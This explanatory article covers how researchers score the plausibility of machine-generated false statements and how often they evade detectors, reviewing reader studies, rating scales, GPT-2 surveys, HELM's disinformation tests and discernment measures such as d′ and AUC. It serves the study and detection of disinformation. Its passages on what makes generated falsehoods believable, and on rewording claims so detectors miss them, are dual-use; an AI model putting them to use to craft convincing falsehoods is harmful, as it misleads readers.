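# Measuring how plausible machine-generated false statements are, and how well they escape detection

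## What a plausibility score measures and why researchers compute one

A plausibility score is a number showing how likely a scorer rates a statement to be true, whether or not it is true. The scorer may be a person, a trained classifier or a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models can easily write fluent false statements, and researchers use plausibility scores to compare models, build detection tools and study readers. They often also measure stealth, which is how often false statements pass a specified check when the check has a set rate of false alarms (true statements wrongly flagged as false).

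Researchers use several terms for false content. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), uses "misinformation" for false or misleading information, regardless of intent. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), a large benchmark usually called HELM, defines disinformation as false information that someone spreads to deceive, mislead or otherwise influence a target. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model produces, often by guessing when it lacks the fact.

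The same sentence can be a hallucination, misinformation or disinformation. Suppose a chatbot hallucinates that the fictional town of Ostley will charge for entry to its library, when the council has made no such decision. A resident who repeats the claim in good faith spreads misinformation, and an opponent of the council who repeats it knowing it is false spreads disinformation. Because the wording is the same each time, a score that depends only on the wording and a reader's reaction to it gives no information about intent.

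The definition of hallucination comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), who give a harmless example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked an open-weight model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. A stranger to Kalai would have no reason to doubt any of them, since a wrong date looks just like the right one. Their mathematical analysis starts with a set of plausible strings and divides it into valid strings and errors. For any one person's birthday, the errors outnumber the correct claim by 364 to one. The analysis treats a string as either plausible or not, whereas a plausibility score measures how plausible it is.

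### Truth and plausibility

Psychologists studied plausibility long before language models existed, and they never settled on one definition. *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* (Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 22 articles from four fields and found accounts based on logical consistency, trust in the source, simplicity, and the ease of recalling similar cases, among others. A common theme is fit with what the reader already knows. For example, most people have seen something like a bottle rolling off a shelf and smashing, but not one melting when it hits the floor, even though a hot enough room could explain it.

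Plausibility is also looser than probability. *Optimizing climate change communication* notes that a person may find two rival explanations of the same event plausible at once, such as climate change and an asteroid impact as causes of the dinosaurs' extinction. Plausibility scores for competing statements therefore need not add up to one. For example, a reader can find it quite plausible both that Ostley will charge for its library and that it will keep the library free.

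Since the judgement rests on prior knowledge and not on the facts, every combination of truth and plausibility can occur:

| | Seems likely to most readers | Seems unlikely to most readers |
|---|---|---|
| **False** | Ostley will charge for entry to its library. | Ostley's library will lend books only to horses. |
| **True** | The Pacific is the largest ocean. | Wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. |

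A statement's column depends on who is reading, though its row does not. A zoologist would move the wombat statement to the left, and an Ostley councillor who had sat through the budget meeting would move the library charge to the right. A plausibility score therefore depends on both the statement and the scorer, and it has no clear meaning unless the scorer is identified.

The table shows that truth and plausibility are logically separable, but in practice they tend to go together. According to *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*, plausibility separates truth tellers from liars better than most other verbal cues, even though it is an overall impression and can't be counted in a transcript. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, lay observers rated interviewees' plausibility on a ten-point scale, giving truth tellers 6.75 on average and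 liars 5.59. The ratings overlapped considerably. If they followed bell curves with the spreads reported in the study, a randomly drawn rating of a truth teller would be higher than one of a liar about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure is for people giving accounts in interviews and may not apply to text from a language model that has learned to imitate the style of true accounts.

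### What plausibility is not

Four other properties of a text are easy to confuse with plausibility, and some studies measure one but call it another. The library claim helps distinguish them.

Credibility is how trustworthy a text and its apparent source seem. It includes plausibility as well as cues such as bylines and named institutions. Most readers would trust the sentence about the library charge more in a council newsletter than on an unsigned scrap of paper, even though its claim is the same. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya et al., 2024), which reviews 175 papers, treats credibility as broader than truth as well, so a text can lack credibility without containing anything false.

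How plausible readers find a statement depends partly on who makes it. Wertgen and Richter (2020), in *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, wrote short stories in which a character with high or low expertise made a statement that either fitted general knowledge or contradicted it, such as that the Atlantic is the biggest ocean. When the statement contradicted general knowledge, readers rated both its plausibility and the speaker's credibility lower if the speaker had high expertise than if the speaker had low expertise. An earlier experiment by Foy and colleagues, which Wertgen and Richter discuss, pointed the other way. Readers read an unlikely report of wolves in the yard faster when it came from a sober guest than when it came from one on drugs. The materials may explain the difference. Wolves in a yard are unusual but possible, so a reliable witness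 can make the report more believable, whereas an expert who gets the oceans wrong just seems less expert. A researcher who wants to measure plausibility alone therefore has to hold the source constant or leave it out.

Persuasiveness is the power of a text to change what people think or want. A resident may find the library charge entirely likely without changing their views on libraries, charges or the council. Plausibility also doesn't depend on approval, so a resident who would welcome the charge and one who would hate it can rate the claim the same. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, a study of conspiracist fiction, measured plausibility and persuasion separately. It measured plausibility by asking viewers whether the video showed things that could happen in real life, and it found no persuasion.

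Whether a statement seems plausible is a separate question from whether it seems human-written. A reader can be certain that a program wrote the library notice and still believe it, or think a person wrote it and find it nonsense. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) measured the two judgments separately. Participants rated each news fragment on two sliders from 0 to 100, one running from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and the other from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". The researchers note that a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation, though a single real-or-fake question would count it as such. Their companion paper, *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), describes the fake-to-legitimate scale as capturing how believable the content appears. "Fake" is ambiguous here, since some participants may take it to mean "written by a machine",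 but the authorship slider at least gives them another place to record that suspicion.

Stealth depends on how a statement is checked. A falsity detector, a program that estimates whether a statement is false, has little evidence to use if it is given only the sentence about the library. If it is also given the council's minutes, it may catch the error at once. The sentence remains just as plausible to a reader who hasn't seen the minutes. An authorship detector, which estimates whether a machine wrote a text, could flag the sentence, but that would have no bearing on whether it is true. Wei and colleagues describe a line of research in which rewording a claim changes whether a detector flags it without changing its meaning. For human checkers, stealth depends partly on the time, money and expertise needed to establish whether the claim is true.

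### The four parts of a scoring system

Every plausibility score depends on the same four components, whether a person or a program assigns it.

| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Test statements | Topics, a source of texts (a language model, an archive, or both), and a check on the facts | A fixed list of statements, each with a label for true or false |
| Question | One statement | A task with set wording and a set range of answers, such as "How likely is this to be true?" from 1 to 7 |
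| Scorer | The statement and the question | One answer |
| Combining rule | All the answers | A score for a statement, a generator, or a reader |

*Beyond Belief* (2026) studied how readily language models accept misinformation. Three models rated the credibility of 250 generated narratives and 250 pieces of genuine information on matching topics, using a seven-point scale. The study then calculated the difference between each model's average ratings for the two groups. All three models rated the genuine material higher, but only by 0.38, 0.61 and 0.62 of a point, and all three rated the generated narratives above the middle of the scale on average.

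The paper warns against reading this result as a serious failure to spot falsehoods, based on an audit of the facts in the narratives. A generated narrative is not necessarily false, and if the first part of the system does not produce reliable labels, the later parts cannot supply them. The scorer also needs to be chosen carefully. A fourth model, GPT-4o-mini, had already been used as a judge during generation, so the paper reports its ratings for comparison but does not count them as independent.

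The combining rule also limits what a score can show, and more data will not remove those limits. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) collected 5,714,201 ratings of 2,778 short claims from 2,058 simulated readers. These were language models told to answer as people with given profiles. With so many ratings, even a small difference between group averages is easy to establish, but the paper cautions that such a difference does not show that the simulated readers could tell individual fact-checked claims from generated ones. Testing that requires a different calculation on the same answers, such as one from signal detection theory.

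Srba and colleagues found no standard scale for credibility, whether a system sorts texts into categories or gives them a number. A 5 from one study can be compared with a 5 from another only if all four parts match.

### Who uses the scores

Developers and evaluators want to know how much harm a model could do if someone misused it. HELM, which tested 30 language models in 2022, measured most things automatically, but for disinformation it reported that "no established automated evaluations exist". It paid crowd workers to judge the models' text instead, and the expense limited this test to six models. In one task the models wrote headlines supporting a given thesis, drawn from 87 theses about COVID-19 and climate change. In another they wrote social media posts meant to divide groups of people. Three workers judged each text, and HELM averaged their answers.

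For the headlines, workers rated on five-point scales whether the headline supported the thesis and whether its style made it look like a real news headline. Average support ranged from 3.43 to 4.22 across the six models, while average style ranged from 1.27 to 4.41. GLM had the lowest style score but averaged 3.95 for support, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden. It also did badly on style in the social media task, where Liang and colleagues noticed that it often failed to stop writing at the end of the message.

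The two questions measured how well a text served a propagandist's brief, not whether anyone would believe the headline. The workers also knew that a computer had written the text and that it might be false, which would have affected any answer about belief. HELM recommended treating the results as a lower bound on the risk, because a determined user could get better texts from the models, but it acknowledged that workers without expertise in disinformation might overrate the texts.

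Later evaluations followed this pattern for some time. For *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), members of the research team answered six questions about each of 840 texts from seven models, with two people rating each text. The questions covered coherence, resemblance to a news article, agreement with the false narrative, and the number of arguments for and against it. Again, none covered belief. *C²LEVA* (2024), a benchmark in Chinese and English, still found no well-established automatic metric for disinformation and reused HELM's instructions for human judges. The millions of machine ratings in the 2026 studies are a recent development.

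People who build detectors use plausibility scores as training data. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) measured how much readers trusted false news stories, some written by people and some by ChatGPT, with the aim of building a tool that flags untrustworthy content online. A tool trained on such scores predicts which stories readers will trust, which helps in deciding what to flag first but doesn't identify which stories are false.

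Psychologists and communication researchers use readers' answers to score the reader rather than the statement. When everyone judges the same statements, differences in the answers reflect differences between people. Loth and colleagues found that participants who reported more familiarity with fake news judged authenticity somewhat more accurately, with a correlation of 0.29.

Finally, fact-checkers have more claims than they have time to check. For *Misinformation as a Harm*, Sehat, Li and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 fact-checkers from 15 countries and found that most choose what to check case by case, without a settled method. They proposed a questionnaire with five dimensions of urgency, one of which is how believable a claim is to a specific community. Several questions in that dimension concern the outlet's editorial control, the poster's following, and whether good information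 refuting the claim is publicly available. By the distinctions above, it therefore measures credibility and how hard a claim is to verify as much as plausibility. This mixture may be sensible for fact-checkers, since all of these affect how much damage a claim can do before someone corrects it. But one of the professionals who reviewed the questionnaire warned against adding the five dimensions into a total, because organisations may weigh them differently.

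## Asking readers: questions, scales and test statements

In a reader study, people read a set of statements and answer one or more questions about each. The score a statement gets can change with how the researchers word the questions, which answers they allow, which statements they use and what they tell readers beforehand.

### Four forms of question

The simplest question allows two answers, true or false. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?*, gave 84 people at Penn State University 18 news stories each and asked whether each story was real or fake. Half of each reader's stories were real, and half were false stories that other members of the university had produced with language models. Without using the internet, readers identified roughly 60% of the false stories. Only three readers judged each of the 252 false stories,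 so the share who believed any one story had to be none, a third, two thirds or all. Researchers who want to score individual statements this way need many more readers per statement.

A true-or-false question also hides how sure people are. Someone who finds a story slightly doubtful gives the same answer as someone who finds it absurd. A graded rating separates them, but its meaning depends on the scale's labels. *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (Bashardoust and colleagues, 2024) used a scale from 0 ("strongly inaccurate") to 4 ("strongly accurate"), with a neutral point at 2. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used five points labelled impossible, technically possible, plausible, likely and very likely. Converting both scales to percentages would give the same score to a neutral answer on the first and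 "plausible" on the second, because both are midpoints.

Researchers can also ask several questions about the same text and average the answers, or show readers two or more texts and ask them to choose. In a preliminary test by Palta and colleagues, four people compared explanations by four language models and picked the one that explained best and was most believable. GPT-4o got the most votes, although the judges said the explanations were so similar that choosing was hard. Choices are useful for ranking texts, but they don't show how believable each text is. The winner may be barely believable, or all the candidates may be excellent. The question also has to be about belief. In a test that Jære describes in *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible*, Americans chose which of several excerpts they would rather keep reading, but people can want to keep reading a text for many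 reasons besides believing it.

### Several questions in one score

Any single word in a question can mislead some readers, and averaging several questions reduces the effect of a poorly worded one. *Measuring message credibility* (Appelman and Sundar, 2016) presents the best-known short scale of this kind. Readers rate how well the adjectives "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe a piece of news.

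Appelman and Sundar used confirmatory factor analysis to check that the three adjectives measure the same quality. In this method, researchers state in advance which answers should reflect one underlying quality, then test whether the correlations in the data fit. If the three adjectives all reflect credibility, readers who rate an article as more accurate than other readers do should also tend to rate it as more authentic and more believable, and one common factor should explain the correlations among the ratings. They also reported tests of reliability (whether the items give consistent results) and validity (whether the scale measures what it is meant to).

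The scale dates from a time when few readers would have suspected a program had written their news, and "authentic" has since become ambiguous. Suppose a reader believes a notice about the library charge in Ostley but is sure that a chatbot wrote it. On a seven-point version of the scale, they might rate it 7 for accurate, 7 for believable and 2 for authentic. The average of 5.3 would wrongly suggest that the reader mildly doubts the charge.

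The scale has not become standard. Hanimann and colleagues, in *Believing in Credibility Measures*, reviewed 259 quantitative studies from 1951 to 2018 and found no consensus on how to define or measure credibility. Most studies distinguished in principle between the credibility of a source, a medium and a message, but their scales did not follow this distinction.

Asking more questions helps only if they are about the same thing. In *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) asked readers of news articles six questions. Only one, whether the article looks like real or fake news, is about belief. Three are about the writing: whether the tone is neutral, whether concrete cases support the article's view, and whether it has a main idea. The remaining two, asked after readers learned that the article was false, are about whether the changes to the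 original story seemed malicious and how much of the story was changed. A reader who knows that an article is false can no longer say how plausible it seemed, so these two answers do not belong in a plausibility score. The researchers reported all six separately.

### The GPT-2 surveys

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports two early surveys by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain on the credibility of machine-written news. The surveys informed OpenAI's decisions about releasing its language model GPT-2. Kreps and McCain compared versions of GPT-2 with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training.

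In the first survey, each model continued a real *New York Times* article 20 times, and a person picked the three or four most readable results. Readers considered the chosen stories from the smallest model credible about 66% of the time. They considered those from the two larger models credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for real *New York Times* articles.

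In the second survey, people did not select the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, all starting from the first sentence of the same article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each on a scale from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total from 3–12 to 1–10, which is equivalent to subtracting two.

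The mean scores were 6.07 for the smallest model, 6.72 for the middle one and 6.91 for the largest. The smallest model scored significantly lower than the other two, whose difference could be due to chance. On the original four-point scale, the means are about 2.7, 2.9 and 3.0 per question, so the smallest and largest models differ by less than a third of a point.

The range is so narrow partly because the index weights accuracy, believability and clarity equally, and the last two varied less between models than accuracy did. The index can also give very different stories the same score, because clarity is a property of the writing. A story rated 4 for clarity and 2 for each of the others gets a 6, and so does a muddled one rated 2 for clarity and 3 for each of the others.

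Kreps and McCain also asked readers what they had in mind when they rated a story's credibility. Some readers noticed errors or missing sources but still cited the story's plausibility as the reason for their rating. Others judged the news by what they thought of the US president. One reader objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, and another reasoned that such an event "would have been on the news, but was not". Several suspected fake news, but nobody wrote that the author might not be human.

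The results are hard to interpret beyond the comparison between models. The second survey included no real article, so we can't tell whether 6.91 is high or low for a news story. All the stories were generated from one sentence about one event. Kreps and McCain also surveyed the readers of each model's stories in turn, starting with the smallest model, so any change over time in who signed up would have added to the differences between models.

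### Separate scales for authorship and authenticity

Readers in 2019 did not think of machine authorship, but readers now do, which makes asking whether something is "fake" ambiguous. Loth and colleagues therefore used the separate sliders for authorship and authenticity described earlier, along with a third for familiarity with the topic. Their test fragments could be human-written or machine-written, and either kind could be true or false. The table shows how a reader who is right about everything would answer "Is this real or fake?" under different interpretations of the question.

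| Text | If "fake" means untrue | If "fake" means machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| True, by a person | Real | Real |
| True, by a machine | Real | Fake |
| False, by a person | Fake | Real |
| False, by a machine | Fake | Fake |

The two readings give opposite answers in the middle rows. They give the same answers for true human-written stories and false machine-written ones, so a study that used only those would not reveal the problem.

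Loth and colleagues collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants on text from six language models and from human writers. Authorship ratings for human and machine text were almost identical (a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, well within chance), and no model's text stood out as machine-written. Authenticity ratings also overlapped almost completely.

This evidence is weaker than the total number of judgments suggests. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so if the judgments were spread evenly, only about 46 concerned human writing, too few to rule out a small difference. The reported counts are also inconsistent. According to the paper, every participant judged at least five fragments, with a median of 12, but 1,054 people judging five each would have produced 5,270 judgments, more than the reported total.

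Other researchers ask readers only whether a person or a machine wrote the text. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Chan and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on "humanness" with 2,340 participants. For almost all the tested models released since 2022, readers failed to recognise the text as machine-written more than half the time. Passing as human may matter to someone running a network of fake accounts, but it does not show that readers believed the text.

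### Choosing the test statements

Researchers need readers' ratings of true statements to interpret their ratings of false ones. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), readers rated 20 articles connected with South Africa from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The ten false articles averaged 3.37 and the ten true ones 3.27, so readers did not rate the true articles higher. The false articles' average alone would have suggested only that they were mildly convincing. With both sets of ratings, researchers can calculate discernment, which is how much more readers believe true statements than false ones, and separate it from the response criterion, which is readers' general readiness to call things true.

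The true statements used as controls also affect how hard the test is. Wang and colleagues found that readers did no better on real stories than on false ones. They suggest that the real stories they selected needed as much critical thought as the fakes. Ordinary news might have been easier to judge.

Testing whether machine authorship makes a falsehood more believable requires human-written falsehoods for comparison. The South African study had none, because a language model wrote all its false articles. In a study by Bashardoust and colleagues, 988 participants rated ten human-written and ten machine-written false items about COVID-19, without knowing that all of them were false. Because there were no true items, a low rating could reflect either an ability to spot errors or a general distrust.

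The two sets of falsehoods should also make similar claims, or one set may simply contain wilder ideas. In *Synthetic Lies*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by pairing human-written and machine-generated texts that tell the same false story about COVID-19, while letting the model choose its own wording.

The texts also need to be similar in length, because a longer text has more room for both supporting detail and contradictions. Studies of tweets or headlines mostly avoid this problem because every item is short. Other differences in style may matter less than researchers expect. The true and false South African articles differed in reading ease and emotional tone, but neither difference seemed to affect the ratings, although 20 articles are too few to rule out an effect.

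Readers who remember an event can answer from memory, and their rating then gives little information about the text. One solution is to use events too recent or too obscure for readers to have heard of. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, instead showed people headlines with pictures, asked at the end which pictures they had seen before, and dropped their answers for those pictures. Participants had already seen 1.3% of the real images and 0.4% of the AI-generated ones, so keeping these answers would probably have favoured the true headlines slightly. The researchers also avoided politics and health, where readers' existing attitudes could decide the answer, and tested the headlines beforehand to get a wide range of believability.

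However, a test that uses unfamiliar events measures only how well people can judge from the text. In daily life, they also reject many falsehoods because they know something about the subject.

Finally, researchers must decide whether to select among a model's outputs. In the two GPT-2 surveys, the best few of 20 stories show what a person could get from the model with a little patience, while an unselected set shows what the model typically produces. Selection also affects the human-written texts used for comparison, where it is easier to overlook. Loth and colleagues took human-written falsehoods from databases of known misinformation, and Zhou and colleagues started from existing collections. A falsehood usually enters such a collection because someone noticed it, so these texts may be more successful than the average human falsehood. Readers may also be more likely to recognize them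 as false, which would make them less convincing.

### How the procedure changes the answer

Readers' answers depend on the circumstances of the test, even when the statements and the question stay the same. Wang and colleagues told participants that they would be sorting fake stories from real ones, and participants leaned towards "fake" throughout. This bias makes readers catch more false stories but also reject more true ones, so they get no better at telling true from false.

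In *Label Effects* (2026), Sun, Wu and colleagues found that readers trusted the same content more when a label attributed it to a human than when it attributed it to AI. Eye-tracking showed that readers relied heavily on the label. An experiment with 433 people, described in The Debrief's *AI-generated content*, had more mixed results. GPT-4 wrote all the posts, on topics such as food safety and heart health, and some carried a notice that AI had generated them. The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts but often raised that of false ones. The results may differ partly because the first experiment compared AI labels with human labels, while the second compared them with no label.

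A trusted outlet's name can matter more to readers than whether a message is true. Vaccari et al. (2025), in *Credibility as a double edged sword*, showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users true or false news messages attributed to BBC News or to no source. The BBC's name made messages more credible, and readers responded to false messages with the BBC's name much as they did to true messages.

Earlier tasks can affect later answers. In Guo and colleagues' main experiment, 212 people first rated how realistic and surprising each picture was and how much evidence it gave for its headline. They then saw the same items again and rated their belief in each headline from 0 to 10. In a second experiment, 150 other people rated their belief without doing the first task.

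| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the pictures first | 4.14 | 4.81 |
| Gave only belief ratings | 4.41 | 4.78 |

People who had examined the pictures believed false headlines less and true headlines about as much. The difference of 0.27 is small on an eleven-point scale, but discernment was low to begin with and rose from 0.37 to 0.67. Guo and colleagues call the finding preliminary. They compared two separate experiments, and the people in the first had also already seen every headline once. The researchers wrote the false headlines themselves and used AI only for the pictures, so the result is about how people inspect evidence and does not show how they respond to machine-written text.

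The number of items each reader judges also affects the results. In Loth and colleagues' study, accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments and declined after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". Their companion paper, *Industrialized Deception* (2026), reports that detection of fakes fell by 10.2 percentage points under sustained exposure. These findings are hard to reconcile, since people who call more texts fake should catch more fakes. The evidence for the decline also comes from a minority of participants, because three quarters judged 22 fragments or fewer. It is sensible to keep sessions short and shuffle the order, so that no statement scores low merely because it came last.

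Arguments changed readers' ratings the most. Palta and colleagues took 100 questions from two tests of common sense, one about social situations and one about general knowledge, and used the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o then wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. The arguments described circumstances that would make an answer more or less likely, but gave no new evidence. For example, a dropped glass could bounce if it landed on a rubber mat. Readers saw each answer with the argument for it, the argument against it or both, and five people rated it in each condition, for 3,000 ratings in all. The researchers compared these with 1,000 ratings from an earlier study in which readers saw no arguments.

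| Arguments shown | Social: correct answers | Social: wrong answers | General: correct answers | General: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments in favour made wrong answers more plausible but correct answers less plausible, which shrank the gap between them from 1.76 to 1.03 points on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the general ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that people usually don't argue for the obvious, so when someone does, readers may infer that the answer is less certain than they had thought. Careless answering would also pull high and low ratings towards the middle, but it cannot explain the whole pattern, because arguments against the wrong answers pushed their ratings even further from the middle.

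The wrong answers in this study were unlikely rather than strictly false, and the questions were about everyday life, so the size of the effect may not carry over to news. But the study suggests that a claim may score differently on its own than in an article. For example, readers might rate a sentence saying that Ostley will charge for its library quite differently after a paragraph about the council's budget.

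### Machine-written and human-written falsehoods compared

In some experiments, readers found machine-written falsehoods slightly more credible than human-written ones. In others they found them slightly less credible, and some experiments found practically no difference. These results suggest that machine authorship does not make a falsehood much less credible when readers aren't told about it.

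Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, asked 697 people to judge whether tweets on subjects such as climate change and vaccine safety were true or false. Williams and colleagues report that respondents scored 0.92 for recognising false tweets written by people and 0.89 for those written by GPT-3. The difference is statistically clear but small, and readers spotted most of the false tweets of either kind. GPT-3's true tweets were also easier to understand than people's, so GPT-3's advantage was not specific to falsehoods.

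The test that Jære describes, part of a Norwegian project called NxtGenFake, had a similar result. Americans who did not know the source of the texts rated AI-generated disinformation as more credible and more informative than disinformation written by people, and significantly more of them wanted to keep reading it. The AI texts did not score highly on emotional appeal, which surprised Silje Susanne Alvestad, a linguist on the project. Jære does not give the number of participants or the size of the differences, so it is hard to know how far to trust the result.

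Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared GPT-3's articles with the original propaganda they were based on. They asked readers whether an article was trustworthy and whether it was meant to report facts or to persuade them of a viewpoint. GPT-3's articles did as well as the originals or better on both questions. However, propaganda can be accurate in its details, so this is only indirect evidence about false statements.

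By contrast, participants in a study by Bashardoust and colleagues rated machine-written falsehoods about COVID-19 as less accurate than human-written ones. Every item in the study was false, so true stories mixed into one group cannot explain the difference.

Other comparisons found hardly any difference. In *Beliefs and Sharing Intentions of Human- and AI-Generated Fake News*, people in 27 European countries rated eight headlines about the war between Russia and Ukraine, half of them written by GPT-4 and half false. They believed false headlines less than true ones whoever had written them, and authorship made a minimal difference. This is one of the better designs for the question because it includes true and false headlines from both humans and GPT-4, but two headlines in each group are very few. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*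 describes a test in which 880 American adults were asked to read articles from a real propaganda site, published either before or after it began using AI. Readers of the earlier and later articles did not differ significantly in how credible they found the site or how much they agreed with the articles.

The studies differ in too many ways to say which difference explains their conflicting results. They asked readers for true-or-false judgments, ratings of accuracy and ratings of trust, on topics from vaccines to war, and compared the machine's text with tweets, false news items and professional propaganda. Where the reports name a model, it is GPT-3 or GPT-4, both several generations old by late 2026. The human-written falsehoods vary just as much, and a machine can seem more credible than people simply because a researcher collected weak ones.

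## Turning ratings into a score: averages, discernment and item difficulty

The simplest plausibility score for a false statement is its average rating, or the share of readers who call it true. Both scores fall when readers lean towards "fake" in general, as they did in Wang and colleagues' experiment, even if the readers are no better at telling true from false. In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, students who scored higher on open-minded thinking rated both false and true news as less reliable, so ratings of the false news alone would have made them look like better judges.

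This problem affected research on Bad News, a browser game that teaches players six common misinformation techniques by having them use the techniques in a simulated social network. In the first evaluation, players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game than before it, which the researchers took as early evidence that the game protected players against misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reviews later analyses that also considered true headlines. Most of these found that players had become more suspicious of headlines in general, and few found more than a slight improvement in telling true from false.

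### Discernment and the response criterion

The simplest measure of discernment is the discernment gap, the average rating of true statements minus the average rating of false ones. For true-or-false answers, this is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The hit rate, H, is the share of true statements that readers accept as true, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false statements that they accept as true. (A detector's false alarm is the opposite mistake.)

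Signal detection theory gives a more detailed account. It assumes that each statement leaves the reader with an impression of how likely it is to be true, and that the reader answers "true" when this impression is stronger than some threshold. True statements leave stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve, and the two curves are equally wide, researchers can work out two quantities from H and F:

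d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first quantity, d′ or "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It is 0 for readers who can't tell true from false. The second, c, is the response criterion, the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is negative for readers who accept statements readily and positive for readers who reject them readily.

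Suppose a group of readers accepts 80% of true statements and 60% of false ones. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.60) is 0.25, d′ is 0.59 and c is −0.55. After seeing a warning about fake news, the readers accept 60% of true statements and 40% of false ones.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted | 80% | 60% |
| False statements accepted | 60% | 40% |
| Discernment gap | 20 points | 20 points |
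| d′ | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| c | −0.55 | 0 |

The false statements now look 20 points less plausible, but readers are no better at telling them from true ones. The discernment gap is unchanged and d′ is slightly lower, so the main change is in the readers' threshold for judging a statement true.

The gap and d′ can diverge by much more than this. By the formula, a more trusting group with the same d′ of 0.59 that accepts 95% of true statements would also accept about 85% of false ones, so its gap would be only 10 points. That is half the earlier gap, even though the readers are just as good at telling true from false. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke criticise the gap for depending on the response criterion in this way in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*.

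However, d′ is independent of the threshold only if the two curves are equally wide. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* explains that d′ otherwise mixes accuracy with response bias. False statements may well vary more than true ones, since they range from the mundane to the absurd. Suppose their curve is 1.5 times as wide as the curve for true statements, and the centres are one standard deviation of the true statements apart. Two groups of readers form the same impressions of the statements but set different thresholds. Readers with a threshold halfway between the centres have a d′ of 0.83, while stricter readers, whose threshold is one standard deviation of the true statements higher, have a d′ of 0.50.

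AUC avoids this assumption. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a reader rates three true statements 6, 5 and 3 on a seven-point scale, and two false statements 4 and 3. Of the six possible pairs of a true and a false statement, the true one is rated higher in four, lower in one and the same in one, so AUC is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. If a more cautious reader gives the same ratings except for a 5 in place of the 6, the discernment gap shrinks from 1.17 points to 0.83, but AUC stays at 0.75.

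The name, short for "area under the curve", comes from another way of calculating the same number. Seabrooke and colleagues treated each point on the rating scale as the cut-off for "true", plotted the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each cut-off, and measured the area under the curve. *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* gives two reasons for preferring AUC to d′: AUC uses the full range of the scale, and it doesn't require assumptions about the underlying distributions.

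AUC loses much of this advantage when readers can answer only "true" or "false". AUC calculated directly from such answers equals (1 + H − F)/2, which is the discernment gap on a different scale. In the example with the warning, AUC is 0.60 both before and after the warning. With graded ratings, the two measures can lead to different conclusions. In the experiment with people in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, a briefing raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.80 but did not significantly change the discernment gap.

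### Doubt without better judgement

In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether lessons about generative AI help people recognise false news. They randomly divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups. One watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation, another watched a similar video about making art, and the third watched no video. Everyone then saw eight news items, each with a headline and a picture, and answered whether the event had ever occurred. Four items were genuine, and four were false and made with AI.

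People who had watched the disinformation video were more likely to call news false than people who had watched nothing, with an odds ratio of 1.16. This is a small effect, equivalent to raising a 50% chance of answering "false" to about 54%. It applied to genuine and false news alike, and d′ was practically the same in the two groups, at 0.14 and 0.12. The art video had no significant effect on how often people called news false. (The paper gives this group a d′ of 0.52, apparently a misprint, since the confidence interval beside it runs from 0.03 to 0.38.)

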